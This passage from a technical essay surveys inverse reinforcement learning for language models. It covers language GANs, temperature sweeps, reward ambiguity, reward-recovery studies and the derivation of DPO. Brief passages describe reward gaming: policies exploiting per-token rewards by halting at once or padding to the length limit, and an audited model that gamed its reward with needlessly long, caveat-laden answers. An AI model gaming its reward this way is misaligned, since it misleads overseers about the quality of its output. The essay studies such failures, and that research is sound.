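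Instability may be the largest of these costs, because it wastes whole runs. Wulfmeier and colleagues could train T5 with GAIL only by starting from a model already trained with SFT, and they found GAIL very hard to stabilize on PaLM 2, a later Google model. Part of the difficulty is specific to text. A simulated robot usually can't end the episode, but a language model can end its response at any token. If the discriminator gives each token a reward of −0.5, a response of one token earns −0.5 and a response of 100 tokens earns −50, so the policy learns to stop at once. If each token earns +0.5, the policy learns to keep writing until it reaches the length limit. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' summarization runs with positive rewards, the policy often did this, and the summaries got worse. Adding the SFT loss to the policy's objective helped control the length.

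A developer could plan for a method that takes three times as long per step as SFT. But if the first three attempts collapse and the fourth succeeds, training takes twelve times as long in total, and nobody can know in advance how many attempts it will take. Cai and colleagues stabilized training on mathematics by combining several fixes, but on poetry the rewards of both the policy and the critic still oscillated.

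## What happened when adversarial imitation was tried on text before 2022?

Researchers struggled to stabilize adversarial training on text long before Wulfmeier and colleagues tried GAIL on PaLM 2. From 2016 onwards, several groups trained text models against learned discriminators, but by 2020 the approach had a poor reputation. They called their systems language GANs, after generative adversarial networks, which had worked well for images. A GAN trains a generator to fool a discriminator. In a language GAN, the generator is the policy and real text serves as the demonstrations, so training one is adversarial imitation.

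### SeqGAN and four obstacles

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained the policy on its own text to avoid exposure bias. The policy was a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network that preceded transformers. The discriminator was a convolutional network that estimated the probability that a finished text was real.

The first obstacle is that text consists of discrete tokens. An image generator can follow the discriminator's gradient directly, because the gradient may show that a pixel should be slightly brighter. A policy that has written "cat" can't move that word 1% of the way towards "dog", since there is probably no token at that point. Yu and colleagues therefore treated the discriminator's output as a reward and used a policy gradient:

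$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Here $b$ is a constant, usually the average reward. Subtracting it doesn't change the gradient estimate on average, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero. Texts that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. No gradient has to pass through the discriminator, but the estimate is noisy because each whole text gets only one score.

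That number is also available only when the text is finished, which makes it hard to work out which words were responsible for it. At each position, Yu and colleagues had the policy complete the text several times and averaged the completions' scores. With ten completions at each of the first 19 positions, learning from one 20-token text takes 190 extra samples.

A discriminator can also be too accurate for the policy to learn from. Suppose it separates real from generated text perfectly and gives every generated text a 0.001 probability of being real. Then $r(y)$ equals $b$ for all of them, and the policy learns nothing even if some texts are much better than others. A weak discriminator is a problem too. When Yu and colleagues trained the policy for many steps between discriminator updates, the discriminator fell behind the policy and its rewards became misleading. Training was stable when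 they retrained the discriminator after every round of policy training.

The last obstacle is collapse, in which the policy produces only a few outputs. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the first discriminator gave rewards of 0.31, 0.68 and 1.29. The policy that maximizes this reward always writes C, although the demonstrator wrote C only 53% of the time. The discriminator then learns that A and B are signs of real text, and the policy may switch to one of them. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.20, 0.28 and 0.52, which is close to the demonstrator's mixture.

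Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data. They used a second LSTM with random weights, the oracle, to generate 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as demonstrations. Because the oracle's probabilities are known exactly, they could also score the policy's output by how improbable it was under the oracle, with lower scores being better. Random tokens scored 10.31, ordinary likelihood training (the next-token objective that SFT also uses) scored 9.04, and SeqGAN scored 8.74.

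They then trained on 16,394 Chinese quatrains and asked 70 experts which poems were written by humans. The experts judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human, compared with 42% of those from likelihood training and 60% of the real ones. The result was encouraging, but it rested on only 20 poems from each source, each 20 characters long. SeqGAN also began with likelihood training, so the adversarial stage only had to improve a policy that could already generate text.

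### A reward for every word

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly described text generation as IRL. They replaced the discriminator with a maximum-entropy reward model, in which a small network scored each word given the text before it and the reward of a text was the sum of these scores. They estimated the model's normalizing constant from the policy's own samples, as in guided cost learning, and added an entropy bonus to the policy's objective. Rewarding each word addresses the problem of delayed reward, and the entropy bonus addresses mode collapse.

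The policy was again an LSTM with likelihood pre-training. On the artificial data it scored 6.91, the best published result at the time. Shi and colleagues also trained on 80,000 image captions and 80,000 sentences from film reviews, and asked people whether individual sentences looked real. For captions, they accepted 55% of the IRL model's sentences, 45% of SeqGAN's, 21% of those from likelihood training and 73% of the real ones. LeakGAN, a variant of SeqGAN that gives the policy access to the discriminator's internal features, got 54%, which is a tie with the IRL model given only 20 sentences per method. On the longer film-review sentences, the IRL model led LeakGAN by 46% to 39%.

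Shi and colleagues' overlap measures show why quality alone is a poor test. LeakGAN's captions shared more two-word sequences with the test captions than real captions did (0.91 against 0.84). They suspect that LeakGAN had collapsed onto safe phrases. On a measure of how well the generated captions covered the test set, the IRL model scored 0.87, as high as real captions, and LeakGAN scored 0.79.

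*Dialogue Generation* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2018) applied similar ideas to conversation, where the policy responds to a prompt. It used about 157,000 three-turn dialogues from film scripts, and recurrent networks for both the policy and the reward. In one version, a discriminator classified the whole dialogue as real or generated. In the other, a reward network scored each word of the reply given the conversation so far. Both versions included an entropy bonus.

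Annotators scored replies from 0 (unusable) to 2. Likelihood training averaged 0.40, an earlier SeqGAN-style system 0.39, the whole-dialogue version 0.53 and the per-word version 0.54. The SeqGAN-style system and the whole-dialogue version used the same networks and differed only in their loss, so most of the gain seems to have come from the entropy bonus. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred the per-word version to the whole-dialogue version 36% to 27%, with the rest tied. But annotators agreed only weakly, and they still rated 59% of the best system's replies as unusable, down from 69% with likelihood training.

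### The temperature test

These comparisons mostly left out an easy way to improve likelihood-trained models, which is to adjust the temperature when generating text. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the conversion changes how spread out the probabilities are. If one token is twice as likely as another at temperature 1, it is four times as likely at temperature 0.5. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token.

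Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed how sampling temperature affects the output of a model trained on news. At temperature 2, its grammar broke down. At 1, its sentences were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 0.7 they were good and still varied. At 0, it wrote the same sentence about a company's shares every time.

Earlier papers had usually compared language GANs with likelihood-trained models at temperature 1. This favoured the GANs if adversarial training made their output less varied, and Caccia and colleagues found that the policy's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. They collected published scores on the artificial data and added scores for likelihood-trained models at lower temperatures. The score for the oracle's own text comes from Shi and colleagues.

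| Source of the sequences | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL (Shi and colleagues) | 6.91 |
| The oracle's own text | 5.75 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Yu and colleagues had reported 9.04 for likelihood training at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature scored better than every adversarial method, with no extra training. It also scored better than the oracle's own text, even though at a temperature of 0.001 the model writes a single highly probable sequence over and over. The score is therefore flawed, since a policy could get the best score on this benchmark without imitating the demonstrator well.

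A fair comparison has to measure both quality and variety at many temperatures, because changing the temperature trades one for the other. Caccia and colleagues called this a temperature sweep. To measure quality, they tested how probable the generated text was under a language model trained on real text. To measure variety, they trained a language model on the generated text and tested it on real text. That model does badly if the generated text is repetitive.

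To give adversarial training a fair chance, they also built their own language GAN with improvements from several papers and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as they tried for likelihood training. On both the artificial data and the news data, the likelihood-trained model could still match any level of variety that a GAN reached, by adjusting its temperature, and write better text. On simpler overlap measures for the news data, likelihood training at temperature 0.8 beat LeakGAN on both quality (0.32 against 0.27, where higher is better) and repetitiveness (0.41 against 0.51, where lower is better).

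The best GAN configurations had the smallest learning rates and long pre-training, so they moved least from the likelihood solution. Exposure bias should have hurt likelihood training most on news sentences, the longest texts in the study, but Caccia and colleagues concluded that it was a smaller problem than the difficulty of adversarial training. The overlap measures are crude, and a model tuned to match real text on one of them still wrote incoherent sentences, but the other measures gave the same ranking.

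Lowering the sampling temperature can also outperform the demonstrator, which is one of IRL's main attractions. In the three-response example, a perfect copy of the demonstrator earns an average reward of 1.35. Sampling from that copy at temperature 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.08, 0.21 and 0.70, for an average of 1.62. Recovering the reward and optimizing it with $\beta = 0.5$ gave 1.76. In this example, lowering the temperature achieves about two thirds of that gain without recovering a reward.

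### Pretrained models on both sides

In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) suspected that language GANs had failed because their discriminators gave unreliable guidance. They used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters as the policy and RoBERTa, a pretrained model with 125 million parameters, as the discriminator.

TextGAIL's discriminator scored a human text and the policy's text for the same prompt, and a softmax turned the two scores into probabilities of being the human text. A softmax over two scores is the Bradley-Terry rule, so the discriminator is a comparison reward model trained with the human text always labeled as preferred. The policy was trained with PPO, using the probability assigned to its own text as the reward. Wu and colleagues also put human texts into the policy's training batches with a fixed high reward. These made up 30% of the batch at first and less later, and including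 them had much the same effect as mixing in some supervised fine-tuning.

They ran the temperature sweep that Caccia and colleagues had proposed, and also asked people to choose between TextGAIL and GPT-2 fine-tuned with SFT.

| Task | Prompt | TextGAIL preferred | SFT preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | None | 31% | 28% |
| News sentences | None | 44% | 44% |
| Sentence using three given words | The words | 60% | 35% |
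| Ending for a short story | The story | 61% | 23% |

TextGAIL's gains were significant only on the two tasks with prompts. Without a prompt, a discriminator can judge only whether a sentence looks real in general, which Wu and colleagues note is hard even for people. With a prompt, it can also check whether the text fits the prompt. The texts averaged about 11 words in all but one of the datasets. On that dataset, which consisted of news sentences averaging 27 words, TextGAIL's gain on the automatic measures was not significant. Wu and colleagues suspect that longer text made the discriminator's reward less reliable. So these gains don't show that adversarial training helps most on long text, where errors can compound.

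Pretraining the policy was not enough to make adversarial training work. Training diverged when Wu and colleagues used pretrained models in SeqGAN, and removing either PPO or the human examples from TextGAIL raised perplexity from 15 to more than 110. Starting TextGAIL's discriminator from random weights hurt the policy less, but had a large effect on what the discriminator learned. Wu and colleagues tested the discriminator on picking the sensible ending for a story, a task it had not been trained on. The pretrained discriminator was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the fine-tuned GPT-2, while the randomly initialized one was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. A learned discriminator could therefore serve as a reward beyond the text it was trained on, but it needed knowledge from pretraining to do so.

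### What had changed by 2025

Later work used much larger models. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) take both the policy and the discriminator, which they call the judge, from the Qwen3 family of models. Their largest judge has 32 billion parameters, roughly 250 times as many as TextGAIL's discriminator, and they can make it larger without changing the size of the policy.

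Policy-gradient methods also improved. Yu and colleagues used REINFORCE, a basic form of policy gradient that allows large and erratic updates. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and GRPO, which Bou and colleagues use, keeps responses from looking good just because their prompt is easy. To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, Bou and colleagues also skip its update when its recent accuracy is too high, up to a set number of times in a row. Unlike TextGAIL, their method doesn't train the policy on human examples. Doing so for a reasoning model would require experts to write out their reasoning as well as their answers.

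Finally, the computing infrastructure already existed. *InitialGAN* (2022) lists slow training on sampled text among the most notable limitations of language GANs, because it kept them from being trained on large datasets. By 2025, RLHF and RLVR had made such slow training routine. Bou and colleagues built their method on Prime-RL, an existing open-source reinforcement learning library.

The early failures are therefore only weak evidence against IRL for text. They came mostly from small recurrent networks writing short sentences without a prompt, whereas post-training a language model almost always involves a prompt. But model size alone doesn't explain the failures, since SeqGAN diverged even with pretrained models, and Wulfmeier and colleagues had trouble with GAIL on much larger ones. Training methods also mattered. *InitialGAN* reports beating likelihood training without any pre-training,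 which it describes as a first for a language GAN. The temperature result doesn't depend on scale or training method, so any claim that IRL beats SFT still has to be tested against an SFT model sampled at a well-chosen temperature.

The failures may still have influenced what developers did next. The temperature comparison appeared in 2018, a year before OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments. Those experiments already used most of the parts that TextGAIL would, but their reward came from human comparisons. A developer choosing a reward in 2019 could have seen that human judgements had improved GPT-2 and that training with a discriminator had worked less well than changing the temperature. TextGAIL's better results came a year later, and only on very short texts.

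## Is a reward inferred from demonstrations too ambiguous to use?

Another objection to IRL is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so an algorithm might infer one that has little to do with what the demonstrator wanted. This problem would remain even with perfect training and unlimited demonstrations, whereas language GANs failed largely because they were hard to train.

For text, much of this ambiguity is harmless, and most of the rest also affects rewards learned from comparisons. The serious problems are that an IRL algorithm has to assume how the demonstrator's preferences determine what they write, and that it usually sees only one demonstration for each prompt.

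### Many rewards for one behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterized all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, and for text they may include little else of interest. The demonstrator from earlier writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A perfect optimizer with no drift penalty would mix several responses only if they tied for best. The only rewards that make this demonstrator optimal therefore give A, B and C the same score, and an algorithm that assumed perfect optimization would infer that the demonstrator has no preference among them.

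Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this conclusion because it assumes the demonstrator sometimes gives worse responses. With a zero reward, the demonstrator would write like the reference policy, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the data rule out a zero reward. Cao and colleagues likewise resolve the general ambiguity for problems whose objective includes an entropy term.

Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards along the way, usually to help an agent learn faster, creates a different kind of ambiguity. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a way to do this without changing the best policy. The method assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. (If later rewards are discounted, so is $\Phi(s')$.) Apart from multiplying all rewards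 by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless we know more about the environment. We therefore can't tell a reward from these shaped versions by observing optimal behaviour.

For text, we can work out exactly what shaping does. Let $s_0$ be the prompt, $s_t$ the text after $t$ tokens, $s_T$ the finished response and $r_t$ the original reward for each step. The shaped total is

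$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t+\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential of a terminal state to be zero. With $\Phi(s_T)=0$, the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt. Without this condition, $\Phi(s_T)$ could be any number for each finished response, and shaping could turn any ranking of responses into any other.

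Suppose the model continues "The color of the sky" with "is" and then "blue", and earns 0 for the first word and 1 for the second. The prompt has a potential of 0.2, the text ending in "is" has a potential of 0.7, and the finished response has a potential of 0. Shaping adds the change in potential to each reward, which gives $0+0.7-0.2=0.5$ for "is" and $1+0-0.7=0.3$ for "blue". The total drops from 1 to 0.8, and every other response to this prompt also loses 0.2, so the best policy stays the same.

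Conversely, if two token-by-token rewards for text give every response to a prompt the same total, up to a constant, then each is a shaped version of the other. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so we can define the text's potential as the sum of the differences between the two rewards along that sequence. Shaping therefore accounts for every way of spreading a response's total reward across its tokens. How the reward is spread may affect how fast a policy learns, but not which policy is best.

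Robots face a further ambiguity that text lacks. When an action has several possible outcomes, one can raise the reward for some and lower it for others without changing the average, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution. If the robot moves to a place where those outcomes have different probabilities, the averages change and the original and altered rewards are no longer equivalent. In text, choosing a token has only one outcome, so S'-redistribution can change only the rewards for events that never happen, such as choosing "blue" and getting "green".

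### Inverting the three-response example

So for text, the classical theory leaves only a constant for each prompt. But that is true only if the algorithm knows how the demonstrator responds to a reward. Solving the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. The last term is the unknown constant. With $\beta=1$ and the right reference probabilities, the logarithms for A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding 1.03 to each gives the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

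The demonstrations don't contain the reference policy or $\beta$, and different assumptions about the policy and $\beta$ give different rewards. The table sets A's reward to zero in every row.

| Assumed reference policy | Assumed $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (correct) | 1 (correct) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal probabilities | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.08 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
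| The demonstrator's own probabilities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Every row fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the algorithm wrongly assumes a uniform reference, it attributes the reference policy's tendencies to the demonstrator's preferences. The demonstrator writes A 18% of the time partly because the reference policy is likely to write A, but the algorithm infers that A is fairly good. If a developer then trains the real reference policy on this reward with $\beta=1$, the trained policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.32, 0.31 and 0.37. Its average true reward is 1.06, while a plain copy of the demonstrator would average 1.35.

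Assuming the wrong reference can even reverse the inferred ranking. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, with the same true rewards, the demonstrator would write A 51% of the time, B 26% and C 23%. An algorithm that assumed a uniform reference would then rank A first and C last.

A wrong $\beta$ does less damage. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with $\beta=2$ produce the same best policy as 0, 1 and 2 with $\beta=1$, because that policy depends only on $r/\beta$. The error matters when the developer combines the inferred reward with another. If a checker adds 1 point for a correct answer, that point equals the whole gap between A and B on the true scale but only half the gap on the doubled one.

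When the demonstrator is a person, there may be no correct reference policy. Nobody knows how a writer would have answered a prompt without trying to answer it well, or whether the writer's behaviour follows the formula. In practice, a developer would use the starting model as the reference. The inferred reward would then favour whatever distinguishes the writer from the model, which could include better reasoning as well as stylistic habits such as frequent use of semicolons.

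### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can rule out explanations like those in the last two rows of the table, absurd as they look. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They ask whether an algorithm given an exact description of the behaviour can work out the planner and the reward separately.

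Demonstrations alone can't determine the reward, because any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can be chosen freely. One planner ignores the reward and always does what the person did, so the reward could be zero. This is the row in which the demonstrator's own probabilities serve as the reference. Another planner does the opposite of what the reward encourages. This is the row with $\beta=-1$, where the demonstrator wants to write A and reliably fails. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, fits a reward that gives 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else. Optimizing that reward only reproduces the person's behaviour.

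Watching the person in more environments can remove ordinary ambiguity, but not necessarily this kind. The remaining ambiguity also matters for decisions, because whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour makes that policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so the explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the right one. They also argue that a planner that ignores its reward is among the simplest, while a realistic account of a person's biases is more complicated.

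This part of the argument is less secure than the proof that every reward fits. Program length depends on the programming language, and the authors acknowledge that their claim is false in some contrived languages. They rely on a "reasonable" language, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. The shortest description of a person's behaviour may also refer to goals and biases. The explanation with a zero reward would then need to include that description in its planner, so it would be little or no shorter than the explanation with the person's actual reward. Even so, if the two are nearly equal in length, we can't use length to tell which is right.

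Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring people's goals. People often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions about what others want. An algorithm can't deduce such assumptions from behaviour, so they must be built in. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the demonstrator's errors are random. This is enough to infer a reward, but the reward is wrong when the errors are systematic, as with the demonstrator whose bad habit IRL amplified.

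Learning a reward from comparisons also requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to the reward. The Bradley-Terry rule assumes that judges are more likely to choose the response with the higher reward, so a judge who always preferred the worse response would produce a reversed reward. The labelers who preferred copied summaries in 2019 caused a milder version of this problem. The practical advantage of comparisons is that developers can train judges and check their answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

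Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make a weaker assumption about the demonstrator, that its average reward falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated limit. They keep every reward function consistent with that limit. With several demonstrators, they keep only the reward functions consistent with all the limits.

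In our example, suppose the true rewards are scaled to 0, 0.5 and 1. The demonstrator averages 0.675, which is 0.325 short of the best. If the developer limits the shortfall to 0.325, this rules out the reversed rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, under which the demonstrator would fall short by 0.675. A constant reward survives because the demonstrator can't fall short when every response scores the same. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the surviving reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a worse baseline, such as a pretrained model. With the reference policy as the baseline, this picks the true rewards. But if the developer sets the limit at 0.4, it picks 0, 0.24 and 1, so the result depends on how accurate the declared limit is.

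They tested this on arithmetic problems that a model solves by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. They measured how often the learned reward, built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one. Their method did so 70% of the time on average, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL scored 32%, worse than the 50% they assign to a constant reward, because it treated the common mistakes as preferences. The task is small, artificial and designed around demonstrators with systematic faults, but maximum-entropy IRL can't handle faults of that kind.

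### What comparisons identify

Skalse and colleagues compare sources of data by what each would leave undecided about the reward, even in unlimited supply. They group together all the rewards that would produce exactly the same data. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the use. If every reward in a group leads to the same best policy, a developer who only wants that policy can pick any of them.

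Suppose a judge who never makes mistakes compares responses A, B and C. The judge ranks C above B and B above A whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. A developer who wants only the single best response can use either set, but the choice matters when training includes a drift penalty. At $\beta=1$, the best policy writes C 53% of the time with the first set and more than 99.9% of the time with the second.

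Judges who follow the Bradley-Terry rule reveal more about the reward because they sometimes choose the worse response. If they choose B over A 73% of the time, the reward gap between A and B is 1, and if they choose C over B almost every time, the gap between B and C is large. Demonstrators are similar. From one who always wrote C, we would learn only that C is the best response. If the demonstrator sometimes writes A and B, we can measure all the gaps from how often each response appears.

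For text, then, unlimited demonstrations and unlimited noisy comparisons both identify the reward of each response up to a constant for each prompt. Both also leave the scale of the reward uncertain. If a judge is twice as erratic as the rule assumes, every gap between rewards looks half as large, just as a wrong $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the gaps in IRL. The difference is that IRL also requires the reference policy, which is how often the demonstrator would have written each response anyway. Comparisons don't require it, because the judge only picks the better of two responses, regardless of how often anyone would have written either one.

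The constant for each prompt is harmless in training, which only compares responses to the same prompt, but it can cause errors if a developer uses the scores to filter a dataset. If one prompt's constant is 5 and another's is 0, a single cutoff may keep every bad response to the first prompt and discard good responses to the second. A reward model trained on comparisons has the same problem.

### One demonstration per prompt

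Datasets for supervised fine-tuning usually contain only one response to each prompt. In the three-response example, even ten demonstrations of one prompt give a typical error of about 0.95 in the estimated gap between A and B, which is almost as large as the gap. With 1,000 demonstrations, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.1.

Suppose the only demonstration is C, which doesn't show whether A is better than B. An IRL algorithm will still rank A and B. Starting from a zero reward, the maximum-entropy gradient (each response's share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the policy) is −0.5 for A, −0.3 for B and +0.8 for C. A's reward falls further than B's, which happens to be correct, but only because A is more likely under the reference policy. If the reference probabilities of A and B were swapped, the same demonstration would push B below A.

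And if the single demonstration happens to be A, as it will be 18% of the time, the algorithm ranks the worst response first.

IRL can still be useful here because one network scores the responses to every prompt. It can't learn each response separately, so it learns features that demonstrations tend to share and the policy's responses tend to lack. This worked well for the taxi routes, where the reward had only 22 weights. A language model's reward network has millions or billions, and many combinations of features can separate demonstrations from the policy's responses. Some measure quality, and others measure something incidental, such as length.

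Pretraining narrows the choice of reward, as it did for TextGAIL's discriminator, because a network that already represents meaning can learn a sensible distinction from few examples.

One comparison per prompt also leaves most responses unranked. But it ranks two responses directly, and both usually come from a model similar to the one being trained. IRL gets such a ranking only by assuming that the demonstration is better than the policy's own response.

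### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

The direct way to test this is to train a model on a known reward, hide the reward and try to infer it from the model's responses. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then used the trained model's text as demonstrations and the original model's text as worse examples. With a form of maximum-margin IRL, they fitted a reward that scores the demonstrations above the other text by some margin. They trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

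In the main results, the inferred rewards tell toxic sentences from harmless ones with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, but the detailed error rates on the 500 test sentences work out to about 75% and 85%. The smaller model's reward caught only half of the toxic sentences, while the larger model's caught 95% but wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones. In one sentence about editing Wikipedia, removing an insult raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The larger model's inferred reward rose from −8.74 to −2.27, which still classified the polite version as toxic, and the smaller model's barely changed.

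The set-up also made the problem easier than it would be for an outsider, because each pair used a non-toxic response as the good example and a toxic one as the bad example. These pairs are strong evidence of what the reward measures.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well, but some mostly penalized toxic text and others mostly rewarded harmless text. The team sees this as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. That is reasonable if the developer knows what the task needs, but someone trying to find out what a model was trained for has no way to choose.

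Retraining the original models on the inferred rewards gave results close to RLHF on the true reward. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic response fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for RLHF. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%, but this match is weak evidence because RLHF itself had hardly changed the model. In a separate case where RLHF had worked badly on the smaller model, the inferred reward classified every test sentence as harmless, and retraining on it raised the chance of a toxic response to 16.5%. The formula explains this failure, because if training leaves a model unchanged, the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities is zero for every response and contains no information about the reward.

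Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Llama-2-7B in *IR3*. They trained the model with RLHF on each of five existing reward models, then tried to recover each reward using only responses from before and after training. For every prompt, they took one response from the trained model and four from the original, and fitted a reward network to pick out the trained model's response. The network gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's score. If the trained model's response C scores 2, and the original model's responses A, A, A and B score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the network gives C a probability of $7.39/(7.39+3+2.72)$, or 56%.

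This avoids the normalizing constant $Z$ and means the algorithm needs only samples from the reference policy, not its probabilities. Beigi and colleagues prove that the method identifies the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which agrees with the shaping result. Their proof drops $\beta$, so it identifies the reward only in units of $\beta$ and leaves the true scale unknown.

With 50,000 prompts, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, depending on the reward model. (The introduction reports at least 0.89 in every case, which the detailed results don't support.) The two rewards ranked a pair of responses in the same order 84% to 88% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.79. These measures can't detect a wrong scale, because doubling a reward leaves them unchanged.

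The team also trained new policies from the original model on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to those of the RLHF models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. When the team compared methods, training on the recovered reward reached 48%, and SFT on the trained model's responses reached 39%. DPO, which treated the trained model's responses as preferred to the original model's, reached 50% without recovering a separate reward. If the only goal is to reproduce the trained model, recovering a separate reward added a step without improving on DPO.

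Beigi and colleagues used the inferred reward for auditing instead. They split its score into a sum of simpler features and looked for features that were unusually active when a model had gamed its reward. In a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating a point and adding unnecessary caveats. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it is better at explaining a known problem than at discovering a new one.

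These are good results for IRL, but they were obtained under unusually favorable conditions that don't hold when the demonstrator is a human writer. The demonstrator was a language model that RLHF had trained on a reward with a drift penalty, so it followed the formula at least approximately. The original model was the correct reference policy, and the researchers could sample from it as often as they liked.

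## Are RLHF and DPO already a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

RLHF and DPO infer a hidden reward from human choices, and they connect rewards to policies with the same formula as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Several papers argue roughly that both methods are already IRL, which would mean that developers use it under other names rather than neglect it. The mathematics in these papers is mostly right, but the choices are judgments of finished responses, and neither method looks for a reward that would make somebody's writing optimal. The data matters more than the loss function, since DPO does become a form of IRL if the preferred responses are demonstrations and the rejected ones come from the reference policy.

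### From the best policy to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the formula that recovers a reward from the best policy under a drift penalty:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

To infer a demonstrator's reward, we substitute the demonstrator's policy for $\pi$ in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues instead substituted the policy they were training. The formula then gives the reward for which that policy is optimal, so any language model implies a reward once we choose a reference policy and $\beta$.

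The next step is to ask what this implied reward predicts about human judges. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, only the gap between two rewards matters, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

This removes the sum over every possible text, which was the hardest part of IRL to compute. The remaining terms are easy to compute because a language model can give the probability of any response. The DPO loss is the average, over all comparisons, of $-\log\sigma$ of the gap in implied reward between the preferred and rejected responses. This is the usual reward-model loss with the implied reward substituted in.

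Suppose responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with $\beta=1$. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implied reward is zero and the model predicts that judges choose either response in a pair half the time. The loss on each comparison is $\log 2$, or 0.69. When the policy's probabilities reach 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, C's implied reward is 2 higher than A's, and the model predicts that judges choose C over A 88% of the time. This prediction and those for the other pairs match the judges' actual choices, so training stops there.

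### The same idea from robotics

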